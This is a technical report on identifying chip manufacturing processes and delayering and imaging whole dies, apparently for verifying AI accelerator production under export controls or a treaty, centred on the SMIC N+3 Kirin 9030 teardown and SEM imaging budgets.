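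A newer technique, multislice electron ptychography, recovers the missing depth information. The microscope records the complete pattern of scattered electrons at every beam position, and software works out the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms that would have produced all the patterns. Karapetyan and colleagues, who included researchers from TSMC, tried it on prototype gate-all-around transistors from the Belgian research centre imec. The slice was about 38 nanometres thick and the silicon channel about 5. At a depth of 13 nanometres the channel was intact, but at 23 nanometres hafnium oxide had intruded into it. One of the conventional methods they tested showed an intact channel at both depths.

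The depth information also helps distinguish manufacturing faults from laboratory damage. The team found one intrusion 10 nanometres below the surface of the slice, too deep for the ion beam to have caused it. The whole procedure, from preparing the sample to producing the three-dimensional image, took about two days. Inspectors would seldom need this much detail, because they can count the stacked sheets and measure the pitches in ordinary images if the slices are thin enough.

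Some new processes also move the power wiring to the back of the die. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, Intel's 18A process combines this with gate-all-around transistors. A lamella from such a chip has to include wiring above and below the transistors, and it lacks the thick layer of plain silicon that normally lies beneath them. Backside wiring makes a process easier to recognise, since few foundries have it, but it complicates comparisons of the wiring on the front. Designers no longer have to fit power wiring there and can space the wires more widely, so a looser M0 pitch on an 18A chip isn't evidence of an older process.

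### The Kirin 9030 teardown

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis published an unusually full set of cross-section measurements in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), the first public report from its new laboratory in Oregon. Ahmad and Wagner analyzed the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on its N+3 process. For comparison they took apart the Helio G99, a budget phone chip from the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, made on TSMC's N6 process. Both processes developed from earlier "7 nm" ones. The Kirin die measures about 140 square millimetres and the Helio die about 29.

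Neither chip is an AI accelerator, and TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 would yield too few working dies to be practical for large chips. The method of identification would be the same for an accelerator. Ahmad and Wagner cut lamellae in both directions through logic and memory, and the table shows their main results. The M1 figure for N6 follows from their observation that N6 has one M1 wire per gate.

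| Measurement | Cut that shows it | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | Fin-cut | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Ratio of fin height to width | Fin-cut | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Gate pitch | Gate-cut | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | Fin-cut | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | Fin-cut | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | Gate-cut | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | Fin-cut | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| M3 pitch | Gate-cut | 44 nm | about 40 nm |
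| Transistors per square millimetre | Calculated | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

The images also showed that N+3 places the contact to each gate directly over the working part of the transistor, which saves space, while N6 places it to one side.

Ahmad and Wagner did not count transistors to obtain the density. They used the Bohr metric, a weighted average of two common standard cells:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

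A NAND gate is a simple logic circuit with four transistors, and a scan flip-flop is a larger one that stores a single bit and has extra circuitry for testing. The area of each is its cell height times its width, which is a whole number of gate pitches. A typical NAND gate is three gate pitches wide, so on N+3 it covers 3 × 57 × 228 = 38,988 square nanometres, giving about 103 million transistors per square millimetre. The same calculation for N6 gives about 97 million. Flip-flops have more transistors per unit area, so including them raises the average density for both processes.

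The two chips have the same gate pitch, so N+3's 5 per cent advantage in density comes entirely from its shorter cells. The ratio of the cell heights, 240 to 228, equals the ratio of the densities. An inspector who knows the cell height and gate pitch therefore learns little more from the density figure.

Photographs of the whole die offer a better check. SMIC's previous process, N+2, had a cell height of 252 nanometres, and Ahmad and Wagner's percentages imply a gate pitch of about 63 nanometres. Moving from those dimensions to N+3's should shrink a circuit by about 18 per cent. Die photographs of the Kirin 9030 and its predecessor, the 9020, show that a block of cache memory with the same capacity shrank by 18 per cent. A processor core with almost the same design shrank by about 22 per cent, and Ahmad and Wagner think improved layout explains the extra shrinkage. The agreement between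 the photographs and cross-sections less than a micrometre across is good evidence that the main dimensions are right.

### From pitch to patterning

Pitches also give clues to how a foundry printed its layers. Export controls keep SMIC from buying lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its machines use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength and can't print lines at a pitch below about 76 to 80 nanometres in one exposure. A foundry can make finer patterns with self-aligned double patterning. It prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines. The film from the two sides of each line remains, leaving twice as many lines at half the pitch. Repeating the procedure on the new lines is called quadruple patterning and gives a quarter of the original pitch.

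Ahmad and Wagner infer the patterning method from the finished wires. The M1 and M2 wires are spaced 38 and 40 nanometres apart, which is consistent with double patterning from lines printed 76 and 80 nanometres apart. Double patterning for M0 would have needed lines 65 nanometres apart, which is too fine for deep ultraviolet light, whereas quadruple patterning could start from lines 130 nanometres apart. The M0 wires also alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres, an irregularity that repeated patterning tends to leave.

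The fins were harder to interpret. In the processor cores, they were about 32 nanometres apart within each dense group, but the gaps separating the groups alternated between 78 and 88 nanometres. These spacings alone could have come from a complicated scheme with two printed pitches. Ahmad and Wagner then added measurements from a memory block and found a simpler explanation that fitted both areas, in which SMIC printed lines 128 nanometres apart and divided that pitch by four.

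This reasoning can distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but Ahmad and Wagner say that it does not reveal the wavelength of the light used in printing. They decline to say which layers of the N6 chip TSMC printed with EUV. An agreement that restricted lithography machines could therefore not rely on cross-sections alone to show which machines a factory had used.

### Errors in the measurements

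Ahmad and Wagner warn that their fin dimensions come from "a handful of cuts" and are approximate, but they are more confident in the differences between the two chips. A few of the N6 results are slightly off. They measured a fin pitch of 34 nanometres, although published lists generally give 33 for N7, the process from which N6 descends, and they did not investigate why. They also measured M2 at about 43 nanometres instead of 40, probably because the wires in that spot were sparse.

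Errors of this size make the claim that N+3 is denser than N6 less secure than the claim that the two processes are different. Density depends on two lengths multiplied together, so a 3 per cent error in the scale of one chip's images would change its measured density by about 6 per cent, which is more than the difference between N+3 and N6. Features that do not depend on scale also support the claim that the processes are different. These include the position of the gate contacts and the number of M1 wires, which is three for every two gates on N+3 and one per gate on N6.

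A lamella can also come from the wrong place. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of logic cell in the Kirin's processor cores, so they looked for others in its graphics unit. The cut there seemed to show an unusual kind of logic, with three fins of one transistor type and five of the other in each row. EDS showed that they had hit a memory block next to the logic. Foundries allow memory cells to break many of the rules for logic, and these were 406 nanometres high instead of 228. An inspector who mistook the memory for logic could have reported a manufacturing process that does not exist.

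### TechInsights' earlier identification

TechInsights had identified the same process six months earlier, when observers were debating whether the Kirin 9030 was made with a "5 nm" process, a "6 nm" process or an improved version of N+2. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published on 11 December, TechInsights concluded from structural and dimensional measurements that the process was N+3, a scaled-down development of SMIC's "7 nm" technology. It found N+3 significantly less scaled than the "5 nm" processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights made the measurements available only to customers.

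More detailed studies followed. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), released in March, covered the structures and materials using SEM and TEM images. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructed the sequence of manufacturing steps and the complete set of lithography masks. An inspectorate that only wanted to know which process was used to make a chip could stop after the first stage.

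The two firms reached compatible conclusions from separate samples, which makes a gross error unlikely. But SemiAnalysis already knew which process TechInsights had named. SMIC had not published a roadmap that mentioned N+3, so the firms had no public specification to check against. In practice, "N+3" refers to a set of dimensions that analysts found in a Huawei chip and that differ from those of N+2.

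### Foundry, process version or factory

Cross-sections have a good record of identifying foundries and process versions. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that TechInsights had dismantled a new Huawei laptop and found that TSMC had made its "5 nm" chip in 2020. Some people had taken the chip for a breakthrough by SMIC. In June 2025 similar rumours surrounded another Huawei laptop chip, the Kirin X90, and TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) identified its process as the older N+2. The public summaries do not specify which measurements settled each case.

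No single dimension is enough to identify a manufacturing process. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, and TSMC's N5 family has the same ratio of three M1 wires to two gates as N+3. Inspectors would have to compare the whole set of measurements with cross-sections of chips of known origin. They would need reference chips for every cell type in every process version. N6, for example, offers compact cells with two fins per transistor and faster, larger ones with three.

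Inspectors would need to identify the process separately for each die in a stacked chip. A teardown of Huawei's newer Kirin 9050 Pro found two dies, with the lower one mostly devoted to cache memory and input/output circuits (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). Density figures for such products can also mislead inspectors. Ahmad and Wagner point out that Huawei counts the transistors in all layers but divides by the area of the package footprint, which makes a stack look as if it was made with a much more advanced process.

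Identifying a particular factory is harder, because the process rules and the masks fix most of the pitches. If a second factory adopts the same process, its chips should have nearly the same dimensions. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC, at the government's direction, is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. According to the Reuters report *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (Dawn, 2026), Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was preparing a "7 nm" process at a plant in Shanghai and planned to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

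Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong acquired the technology, although three of its sources said Huawei had helped. Hua Hong is plausibly adopting SMIC's process, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. If so, a cell height of 228 nanometres would point to the N+3 process but would no longer show that SMIC had made the chip.

Small variations between factories might still reveal which one made a chip. *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution* describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in which two factories made the same "350 nm" test chip. Each chip contained 512 small circuits for measuring properties such as the resistance of its wires. A machine-learning program used electrical measurements from 159 chips to identify which factory had made each one, with up to 98.7 per cent accuracy.

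The program could also distinguish two production lots from the second factory with up to 98.8 per cent accuracy. This is a problem for inspectors, because reference chips from one lot may not represent everything a factory makes. The first factory supplied only one lot, so some of the apparent difference between the factories may have been a difference between lots. The chips were far older in design than any AI accelerator, and they contained circuits added for the purpose.

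*A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation* (Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues, 2016) came closer to real conditions by using data from a "65 nm" Texas Instruments radio chip that two factories had manufactured. Its method learns how one approved factory affects one design, then tests whether a new chip fits that pattern. This would suit a treaty because inspectors could compare a suspicious chip with chips from the declared factories without needing a sample from the undeclared one.

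Both methods need a working chip for electrical measurements, and data that outsiders rarely have. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) notes that factories keep most of their test results private, so no one else can build the necessary classifier. A treaty could require each declared factory to supply working chips of every design, from several lots, and to send new ones when the process changes.

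It is unclear whether a few TEM slices could distinguish factories in the same way. Fin shape, wire linings and surface roughness depend partly on equipment and settings, so they might differ even when the pitches match. Karapetyan and colleagues found different roughness on the upper and lower surfaces of the same silicon channel, and traced it to the order in which the layers grew. But they did not compare factories. Before using these features to tell factories apart, inspectors would have to measure how much they vary between chips from a single factory.

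## Removing the layers one at a time

A lamella shows the order and thickness of a chip's layers, but only along a cut a few micrometres long. To follow the wiring across the die, a laboratory has to delayer the chip. An advanced processor has fifteen or more wiring layers with a layer of vias between each pair, so delayering it completely means exposing about thirty surfaces, plus the gates and the silicon. Even a much older "45 nm" test chip had 24 layers, as Patel, Baur and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering*.

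The main difficulty is removing material evenly. The lowest wires are only tens of nanometres thick. If the surface is 50 nanometres too high at one end of the die and 50 too low at the other, a photograph will show the right wires only in the middle. To show a single layer everywhere, the surface has to follow that layer to within about 20 nanometres. The largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimetres. Over a distance of 30 millimetres, the tolerance is

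20 nm ÷ 30 mm = (20 × 10<sup>-9</sup>) ÷ (30 × 10<sup>-3</sup>) ≈ 0.7 × 10<sup>-6</sup>

or less than one part in a million. At the same proportions, a field 30 kilometres wide would have to be level to within 2 centimetres.

The die is already curved, so grinding has to follow the curve. The grinding machine in Asadi's lecture corrected for a bow of more than 100 micrometres, but the thickness of the remaining silicon still varied by 4.4 micrometres, which is 220 times the tolerance. A laboratory can therefore grind close to the circuit, but it needs other methods to remove the fine layers.

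Small differences in removal speed also add up. If one part of the die wears away 1 per cent faster than another, their depths differ by 1 nanometre after 100 nanometres of removal and by 50 nanometres after 5 micrometres, which is enough to lose a thin layer. The finest wires are therefore hardest to expose when they are reached last.

### Selectivity and endpoint detection

Each wiring layer contains both metal and insulation, which rarely wear away at the same rate. The ratio of the two rates is called the selectivity of the process. A process that removes 100 nanometres of copper in the time it removes 50 nanometres of insulation has a selectivity of 2.

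A process with high selectivity removes one material quickly and almost stops at the next, which makes it useful for stopping at a boundary. A selectivity close to 1 keeps the surface flat within a layer of mixed materials. A Sandia National Laboratories patent, *Plasma-based method for delayering of circuits*, covers removing a mixed layer either with a single plasma that removes all the materials at about the same rate or by alternating between two selective plasmas.

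The laboratory also has to know when to stop, a problem called endpoint detection. The simplest solution is to pause often and check the surface under a microscope. This is slow, and dust can settle on the sample each time it leaves the vacuum chamber. Many ion-beam instruments therefore monitor the removal as it happens.

One method identifies the atoms that the beam knocks off. *Whole-Chip Delayering for Failure Analysis and Quality Assurance* (Douglass and Godin, 2023) describes feeding some of this material into a mass spectrometer. The copper signal rises when the beam enters a wiring layer and falls when it leaves. On a chip with seven copper layers, M5 is the third from the top, so an operator who wants to see it can program the machine to stop at the third rise.

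Another method measures the electric current through the sample stage, which changes as the beam passes from vias to wires. Haimson, Dessolier and colleagues, in *Material Analysis of Cu End-Point Detection for Advanced Node PFIB Delayering*, tested how precise this signal is on an advanced processor. The team, from Amazon's chip company Annapurna Labs and Thermo Fisher Scientific, polished the chip mechanically to just above M4. They then removed M4 with a plasma FIB and studied how the beam exposed M3 by giving each of several small areas a different dose of ions.

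At a dose of 0.85 nanocoulombs per square micrometre, the surface was even and the thin cobalt cap over the copper wires was intact. At 0.91, only 7 per cent more, the beam had exposed copper in some places. The stage current, normally about 1,900 picoamperes, fluctuated by 30 as the beam approached the copper. Haimson and colleagues suggest that software could use this fluctuation as a warning.

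However, the stage current gives one reading for the whole area under treatment, so if the surface is uneven, the reading can look right while one corner is already too deep. Spot checks can also miss this. At the 0.91 dose, a lamella from the centre of the area showed no exposed copper, and only a photograph of the full area revealed the copper.

### Six ways to remove material

No single method removes material evenly, quickly and gently across a whole die. The table compares the main methods for the thin lower layers of a large processor.

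| Method | Area | Speed | Evenness | Main damage or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Whole die | Fast | Tends to leave slopes, hollows and rounded edges | Wears through thin layers |
| Wet etching | Whole die | Fast | Varies with the material | Leaves residue; each layer may need different chemicals |
| Plasma etching | Whole die | Moderate | Good within one material | Copper can contaminate the chamber |
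| Broad ion beam | Whole die | About a minute per thin layer | Good near the centre of the beam | Needs careful endpoint detection |
| Plasma FIB | Usually well under a millimetre across | Years for a whole die | Very good over small areas | A strong beam can alter transistors |
| Femtosecond laser | Whole die | Very fast | Too rough for the thinnest layers | Damages material beside the cut |

Polishing and wet etching are the traditional methods for removing layers. The laboratory of Patel and colleagues used both on a circuit from a "130 nm" chip before its 45 nm project. Technicians polished through the insulation until metal appeared, dissolved the metal in acid, and repeated the cycle down to the transistors. The team judged polishing too aggressive for the 45 nm chip, whose gates were only 65 nanometres thick and whose silicon was only 80 nanometres thick.

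Polishing also removes too much material at the edges and corners of a die. Accelerator designers usually put the connections to memory and to other dies there, and inspectors may particularly want to see those connections. In *Novel Die Edge Delayering Methodology with Early Defined Lap Stop* (2025), Lo, Hsu and colleagues at the Dutch chipmaker NXP propose stopping the polishing while several thick upper layers remain and finishing with a plasma FIB. On chips with twelve wiring layers, this gave a flatter surface even within 20 micrometres of the edge.

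A broad ion beam removes material from the whole die at once. Douglass and Godin, of the equipment maker Denton Vacuum, describe argon beams 5 to 20 centimetres wide with currents of up to 1.5 milliamperes per square centimetre. At 1 milliampere per square centimetre, about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> ions strike each square centimetre every second. If each ion dislodges one copper atom, the surface falls by about 0.7 nanometres a second, and the beam removes a wire 40 nanometres thick in about a minute.

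The beam's stated width is the region in which its intensity is at least 90 per cent of the maximum. If a die filled this region, removing a micrometre at its centre could remove as little as 900 nanometres at its edge. A larger beam reduces this unevenness because the die occupies only the middle of the beam. Douglass and Godin give 5 by 5 millimetres as a typical chip size, so their assurances about evenness may not apply to an accelerator with more than thirty times that area.

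A plasma FIB offers much finer control but would take far too long on a whole die. Haimson and colleagues treated squares 20 micrometres wide with a beam of about 1 nanoampere, which is weak enough to keep the surface flat and avoid damaging the transistors. At 0.9 nanocoulombs per square micrometre, each square takes about six minutes. At that rate, reaching the same layer across an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die would take 23 years. Stronger beams are faster, but even Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells these instruments, illustrates the method with an area of 200 by 200 micrometres, 1/20,000 of the area of such a die.

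Lasers are better at removing bulk material than at exposing a thin layer. In *Rapid Chip Reverse Engineering Using Laser, FIB, and SEM*, Maniscalco, Choi and colleagues cut a test chip to several depths with a femtosecond laser and cleaned the surface with a FIB. They also exposed one buried metal layer with the laser alone.

The margin for error is small, though. In *Correlative Laser–FIB/SEM Workflows for Metrology, Inspection, and Characterization of Advanced Microelectronics Packaging*, Mohammadi Anaei, May and colleagues found damage extending up to about 150 nanometres from laser cuts, which is more than the thickness of a fine wiring layer.

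Practitioners seem to prefer to combine methods. More than eighty people attended a session on sample preparation at a failure analysis conference in November 2025. The session's panel recommended combining dry etching with mechanical polishing to keep samples flat, according to *ISTFA 2025 Sample Prep User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026). The panel considered laser delayering inconsistent and potentially damaging, and stressed repeated inspection.

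### Working from the front or the back

The front of a die is the side with the transistors and most or all of the wiring. Once a laboratory has taken the die out of its package, it can start removing layers from either side.

A laboratory working from the front of the die reaches the thick upper wires first and the transistors last. The silicon underneath keeps the die stiff, and small errors in depth matter less in the early layers because these may be more than a micrometre thick. By the time the laboratory reaches the finest wires, however, it has removed several micrometres of material, and any unevenness may have grown.

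To work from the back, the laboratory fixes the die face down and removes the silicon, reaching the transistors and the finest wires first. It then works outwards to thicker layers, which tolerate larger errors. The silicon is hundreds of micrometres thick, and the main risk is destroying the transistors on its far side while removing it.

Xenon difluoride gas can help remove the silicon because it etches silicon much faster than silicon dioxide. Patel and colleagues give a theoretical rate of 40 micrometres a minute. Some chips have a continuous sheet of oxide below the transistors, which stops the gas before it reaches them. Most processors lack this sheet, so the gas can also remove the silicon parts of their transistors.

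A laboratory can also limit the work to one part of the die. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes a search for the memory block that held a processor's built-in instructions. The team polished and plasma-etched the die from the front and found the block at the seventh layer. Because they could ignore the rest of the chip, they could keep the area they needed flatter. They estimated that capturing and processing the whole layout would have taken several months and required a more controlled method.

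### The back-side process for 10 nm chips

*Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, February 2025) is the most detailed public account of delayering a whole modern chip. The process it describes draws heavily on RAVEN, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. RAVEN aimed to analyze complete 10 nm chips. Most of the team worked for Varioscale, a Californian company that specialises in preparing samples. The process has six steps.

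1. A machine grinds the silicon from the back until less than 5 micrometres remain.
2. An SEM photographs the remaining silicon using voltage contrast, in which areas at different electrical potentials differ in brightness. The images reveal the n-wells, areas where the foundry implanted atoms to make one of the two transistor types. This helps the analyst tell the two types apart and later distinguish power wires from ground wires.
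3. Xenon difluoride removes the rest of the silicon and stops at the shallow trench isolation, the oxide that separates neighbouring transistors. The gas also eats away the silicon fins, so the laboratory must study their shape on another sample.
4. A beam of argon ions with an energy of 5 kiloelectronvolts scans the die while a device releases water vapour over it. The beam spot is about 200 micrometres wide. Copper and oxide normally wear away at different rates, but water on the surface slows each material by a different amount until the rates are about equal.
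5. Two detectors measure the ultraviolet light that atoms give off when ions dislodge them. Silicon dioxide produces light at a wavelength of 250 nanometres, and copper and tungsten at 325. A fall in the first signal and a rise in the second mean that the beam has reached metal.
6. An SEM that scans with many beams at once photographs the exposed layer. The laboratory then returns the die to the argon beam and repeats the procedure.

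The first wiring layer, M0, is relatively easy to stop on because it is made of tungsten, a heavy metal that gives a strong ultraviolet signal. DiBattista and colleagues published images of M0, of M1 with the vias next to it, and of M2. In a memory block, individual vias and wires were clear enough to align one layer with another. The M2 wires were intact but varied in brightness, which makes them harder for software to trace.

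The one recurring failure was at the processor's decoupling capacitors, which store charge to steady the power supply. The beam removed material more slowly there, so parts of the previous layer remained after the rest was gone. DiBattista and colleagues attribute this to positive charge that the ions leave behind. They had added an electron flood gun, which sprays the surface with electrons to neutralise the charge, but reported no results from it. Until tests show that it works, an analyst should expect gaps around these capacitors.

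The claim to have delayered the full chip also goes further than the published evidence. DiBattista and colleagues say the process can achieve nanometre uniformity over a whole chip, but the largest image they printed covers about 64 by 50 micrometres (0.0032 square millimetres). That is roughly 1/30,000 of the area of a 100-square-millimetre die and 1/250,000 of an 800-square-millimetre one. They published no map of how evenly the surface wore away and no images of the layers above M2. The method is credible because its steps are well understood and the close-up images are good, but the published results do not yet prove that a laboratory could recover every layer of a large accelerator.

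### Results below 10 nm

Published work on smaller nodes mostly comes from engineers looking for faults in their own companies' products. They usually know where the fault is, so they need to expose only a small area. *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices* (Kirby and Gu, 2024), a white paper from Thermo Fisher Scientific, shows a plasma FIB removing the layers of a "5 nm" chip from M10 down to the transistor contacts. The stage current rose and fell at each layer, which confirms that it is still a usable signal at that scale.

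*Automated Workflow for High-Precision Delayering and Failure Analysis in 7nm Programmable Logic* (2026), presented in October, describes a machine that automates much of the same work. The machine finds its target from reference marks, recognises wiring and via layers as it reaches them, and adjusts its stopping point. This reduces manual labour, but the technique still applies only to chosen regions, not an entire die.

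*Adaptive Milling Guided by a 3D Digital Twin for Large-Area Deprocessing* (2026), by Yuan, Halteh and colleagues at Nvidia, describes a way to remove layers over larger areas. They report that milling a warped chip uniformly often exposes several wiring layers at once. Their system repeatedly photographs the surface, identifies which layer is visible at each point and updates a three-dimensional model. It then removes more material where the surface is too high and less where it is too low.

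The system evenly exposed the layer of solder bumps on a package of about 2,500 square millimetres. Those bumps are thousands of times thicker than a fine wire, so this tested package milling more than die delayering. The team also tried varying the dose of an ion beam on a curved part of a die, but the published summary doesn't give the size of that area or the process node. If the approach works at larger scale, it would directly address accumulated errors, since the machine could correct each layer before starting the next.

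The published laboratory results from 2025 and 2026 therefore do not include a complete die below 10 nm. Academic researchers are further behind. In their survey, Karadağ and colleagues found only four publications on recovering circuits from FinFET chips and none on gate-all-around chips. Commercial and government laboratories may be able to do more than they have published, because they have little reason to publish methods that their customers pay for or that reveal what they can analyze.

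### Power wiring on the back

Back-side power delivery removes much of the advantage of removing layers from the back of the chip. According to AnandTech's *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech*, Intel first builds the transistors and signal wiring, then turns the wafer over, polishes away almost all the silicon, and builds the power wiring on the newly exposed back.

A laboratory that opens this chip from the back finds metal where earlier chips had plain silicon. Xenon difluoride cannot clear a path to the transistors, because hardly any silicon is left and the gas does not readily remove the metal and oxide covering them. The n-wells that voltage contrast would reveal are also missing or covered. The laboratory has to remove the power wiring layer by layer first, and any unevenness this creates carries over to the transistors and M0.

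Reaching the transistors from the front is also difficult, because chipmakers bond a supporting wafer to that side before they thin the silicon. The laboratory has to grind this wafer away and then go through the whole signal stack. Kirby and Gu conclude that laboratories need precise delayering to reach the transistors from either side.

Laboratories have already reached the transistors of chips with back-side power wiring. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (Goh and Wu, 2025) describes a way through this wiring to the active silicon of a "2 nm" chip. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel developed a new procedure for finding faults in chips of this type, including new preparation techniques.

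Both groups were looking for faults and probably had access to design data that inspectors might lack. TechInsights, an outside firm, has also had some success. Its *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026) reports electrical measurements of individual transistors on a commercial 18A processor, which presumably required exposing the transistors' contacts, at least in a small area.

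AI accelerators are likely to adopt this design soon. TSMC presented its A16 process, which combines back-side power with gate-all-around transistors, as a technology for AI and high-performance computing. Digital Citizen's *TSMC’s A16 node brings backside power to its Angstrom era chips* reports that mass production is planned to start in the fourth quarter of 2026, with products expected in 2027 or 2028. An inspectorate that invested only in today's back-side process could find it outdated within a few years.

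### Mistakes and spare samples

A laboratory cannot put back a layer it removed too early. If the beam goes 40 nanometres too deep, it may destroy the wires in that area before anyone photographs them. Stopping too soon is less serious, because the technician can remove a little more, but clearing material left in one corner may require a longer treatment that ruins the rest of the die. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

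If a laboratory has a 95 per cent chance of exposing any given layer properly, its chance of exposing thirty layers in a row on one die is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21 per cent. Raising the success rate to 99 per cent per layer increases this to 74 per cent. Using two dies at the original 95 per cent gives a 93 per cent chance of a complete set of images, provided that a mistake spoils only one layer and the analyst can use the better image of each layer.

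That calculation assumes that mistakes occur at random, but some failures are systematic. The argon beam left material over decoupling capacitors because of how those structures behave, so it would probably do the same on every copy. More samples help with dust, scratches and mistimed stops, but fixing a systematic failure requires a better process.

The laboratory also destroys one die for cross-sections and may use another to adjust the removal rates. The back-side process etches away the silicon fins, so the laboratory may need another die opened from the front. Four or five dies would be a reasonable minimum for a complete analysis of an unfamiliar chip. A package such as Huawei's 910C, which contains two processor dies of the same design, could provide two of them.

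Taking many copies of a chip down to different layers in parallel, as the RAND paper suggests, would save time. But combining images from several dies is risky if inspectors suspect that some chips differ from others. If one chip in ten had an altered M2 layer, the one chip imaged at M2 would have only a 10 per cent chance of being altered, however many chips the laboratory used for the other layers.

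## Photographing a whole die with electron microscopes

A broad ion beam strips a thin layer from a whole die in about a minute, but an ordinary electron microscope could need years to photograph the same layer of an accelerator in enough detail to trace every wire. Full-chip extraction therefore depends on fast microscopes as well as on removing layers evenly.

### How an SEM forms an image

An SEM's beam is a few nanometres wide and crosses the surface line by line, a pattern called a raster scan. The beam spends the same short time, called the dwell time, at each point on a regular grid while a detector measures the electrons that leave the surface. The strength of that signal sets the brightness of the corresponding pixel. The operator chooses the pixel size, dwell time, beam energy and detector.

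Pixel size is the distance between neighbouring points on the grid. Software needs several pixels across each wire and each gap to find the edges. On SMIC's N+3 process, the M0 wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres and are about 23 nanometres wide, which leaves gaps of about 10 nanometres. Each gap spans about ten pixels if the pixels are 1 nanometre, but only two or three if they are 4 nanometres, and then a little noise could make two separate wires seem to touch.

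A longer dwell time gives a cleaner image because the detector collects more electrons. A beam of 1 nanoampere delivers about 12,500 electrons to a pixel in 2 microseconds, but only 78 in 12.5 nanoseconds. If the detector recorded one electron for each one delivered, identical pixels would vary randomly by about 0.9 per cent in the first case and 11 per cent in the second. A laboratory can tolerate the noisier image if wires and insulation differ strongly in brightness. But long dwell times quickly become impractical. *How should a fixed budget of dwell time be spent* (2018) gives the example of a cube 0.02 millimetres wide, which takes nearly eight days to scan with 5-nanometre pixels at 10 microseconds each.

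Raising the beam energy makes the spot smaller. The Swedish university Chalmers lists spot sizes of 4 nanometres at 1 kilovolt and 1.6 nanometres at 20 in its specification *Raith CHIPSCANNER150Two*. But faster electrons also penetrate deeper and return signals from buried layers. In *Trojan Scanner*, Asadi uses these signals to image a chip through its thinned back. Energies of 5 to 10 kilovolts show the areas where the transistors lie, 15 kilovolts shows M1, and 25 to 30 kilovolts shows M2 with slight blurring. On a densely wired modern chip, several layers would overlap in the image, so imaging one layer at a time usually requires a low energy.

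The choice of detector depends on the materials in the layer. Backscattered electrons are beam electrons that bounce off atoms in the sample. Heavy atoms scatter back more of them than light atoms do, so copper or tungsten wires look bright against silicon dioxide. Secondary electrons are slower electrons that the beam knocks loose in the sample. Only those from the top few nanometres escape, and they show edges and height differences.

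A backscatter detector is often the better choice for metal layers. In older chips, the gates are made of silicon, like the transistors beneath them, so the two look almost the same in a backscatter image. A secondary-electron detector can still show the gates' edges. Newer gates contain heavier metals, which makes the choice less clear. Patel and colleagues checked each layer of the 45 nm test chip in a small desktop SEM before photographing it in full, to make sure that at least one type of detector gave enough contrast.

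Insulating materials also accumulate charge from the beam, which can deflect the beam and distort the image. Patel and colleagues reduced this effect with conductive silver paint and a thin coating of gold.

### Calculating the time and data for one layer

An SEM can photograph only a small area at a time, so the stage moves the die back and forth under the beam and the microscope records thousands of tiles. Neighbouring tiles overlap so that software can join them. The minimum time for a layer is

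time = (area ÷ pixel size<sup>2</sup>) × dwell time × overlap factor ÷ number of beams

Kimura, Waite and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Failure Analysis Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance*, worked out an example for the finest layer of a "14 nm" chip. They assumed 1-nanometre pixels and a dwell time of 2 microseconds. One square millimetre contains 10<sup>12</sup> such pixels, and an overlap factor of 1.25 reproduces their result:

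10<sup>12</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> s) × 1.25 = 2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> s ≈ 29 days

A standard greyscale image uses one byte per pixel, so the same square millimetre produces 1.25 terabytes of data. Imaging a single layer of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die would take 800 times as long, or about 63 years, and produce a petabyte (1,000 terabytes).

No laboratory would photograph an accelerator this way. The table shows how the total for one layer of an 800-square-millimetre die changes with the settings if the overlap stays the same.

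| Pixel size | Dwell time | Beams | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nm | 2 µs | 1 | 63 years | 1,000 TB |
| 2 nm | 2 µs | 1 | 16 years | 250 TB |
| 4 nm | 2 µs | 1 | 4 years | 63 TB |
| 4 nm | 0.1 µs | 1 | 72 days | 63 TB |
| 4 nm | 0.1 µs | 91 | 19 hours | 63 TB |
| 80 nm | 2 µs | 1 | 3.6 days | 0.16 TB |

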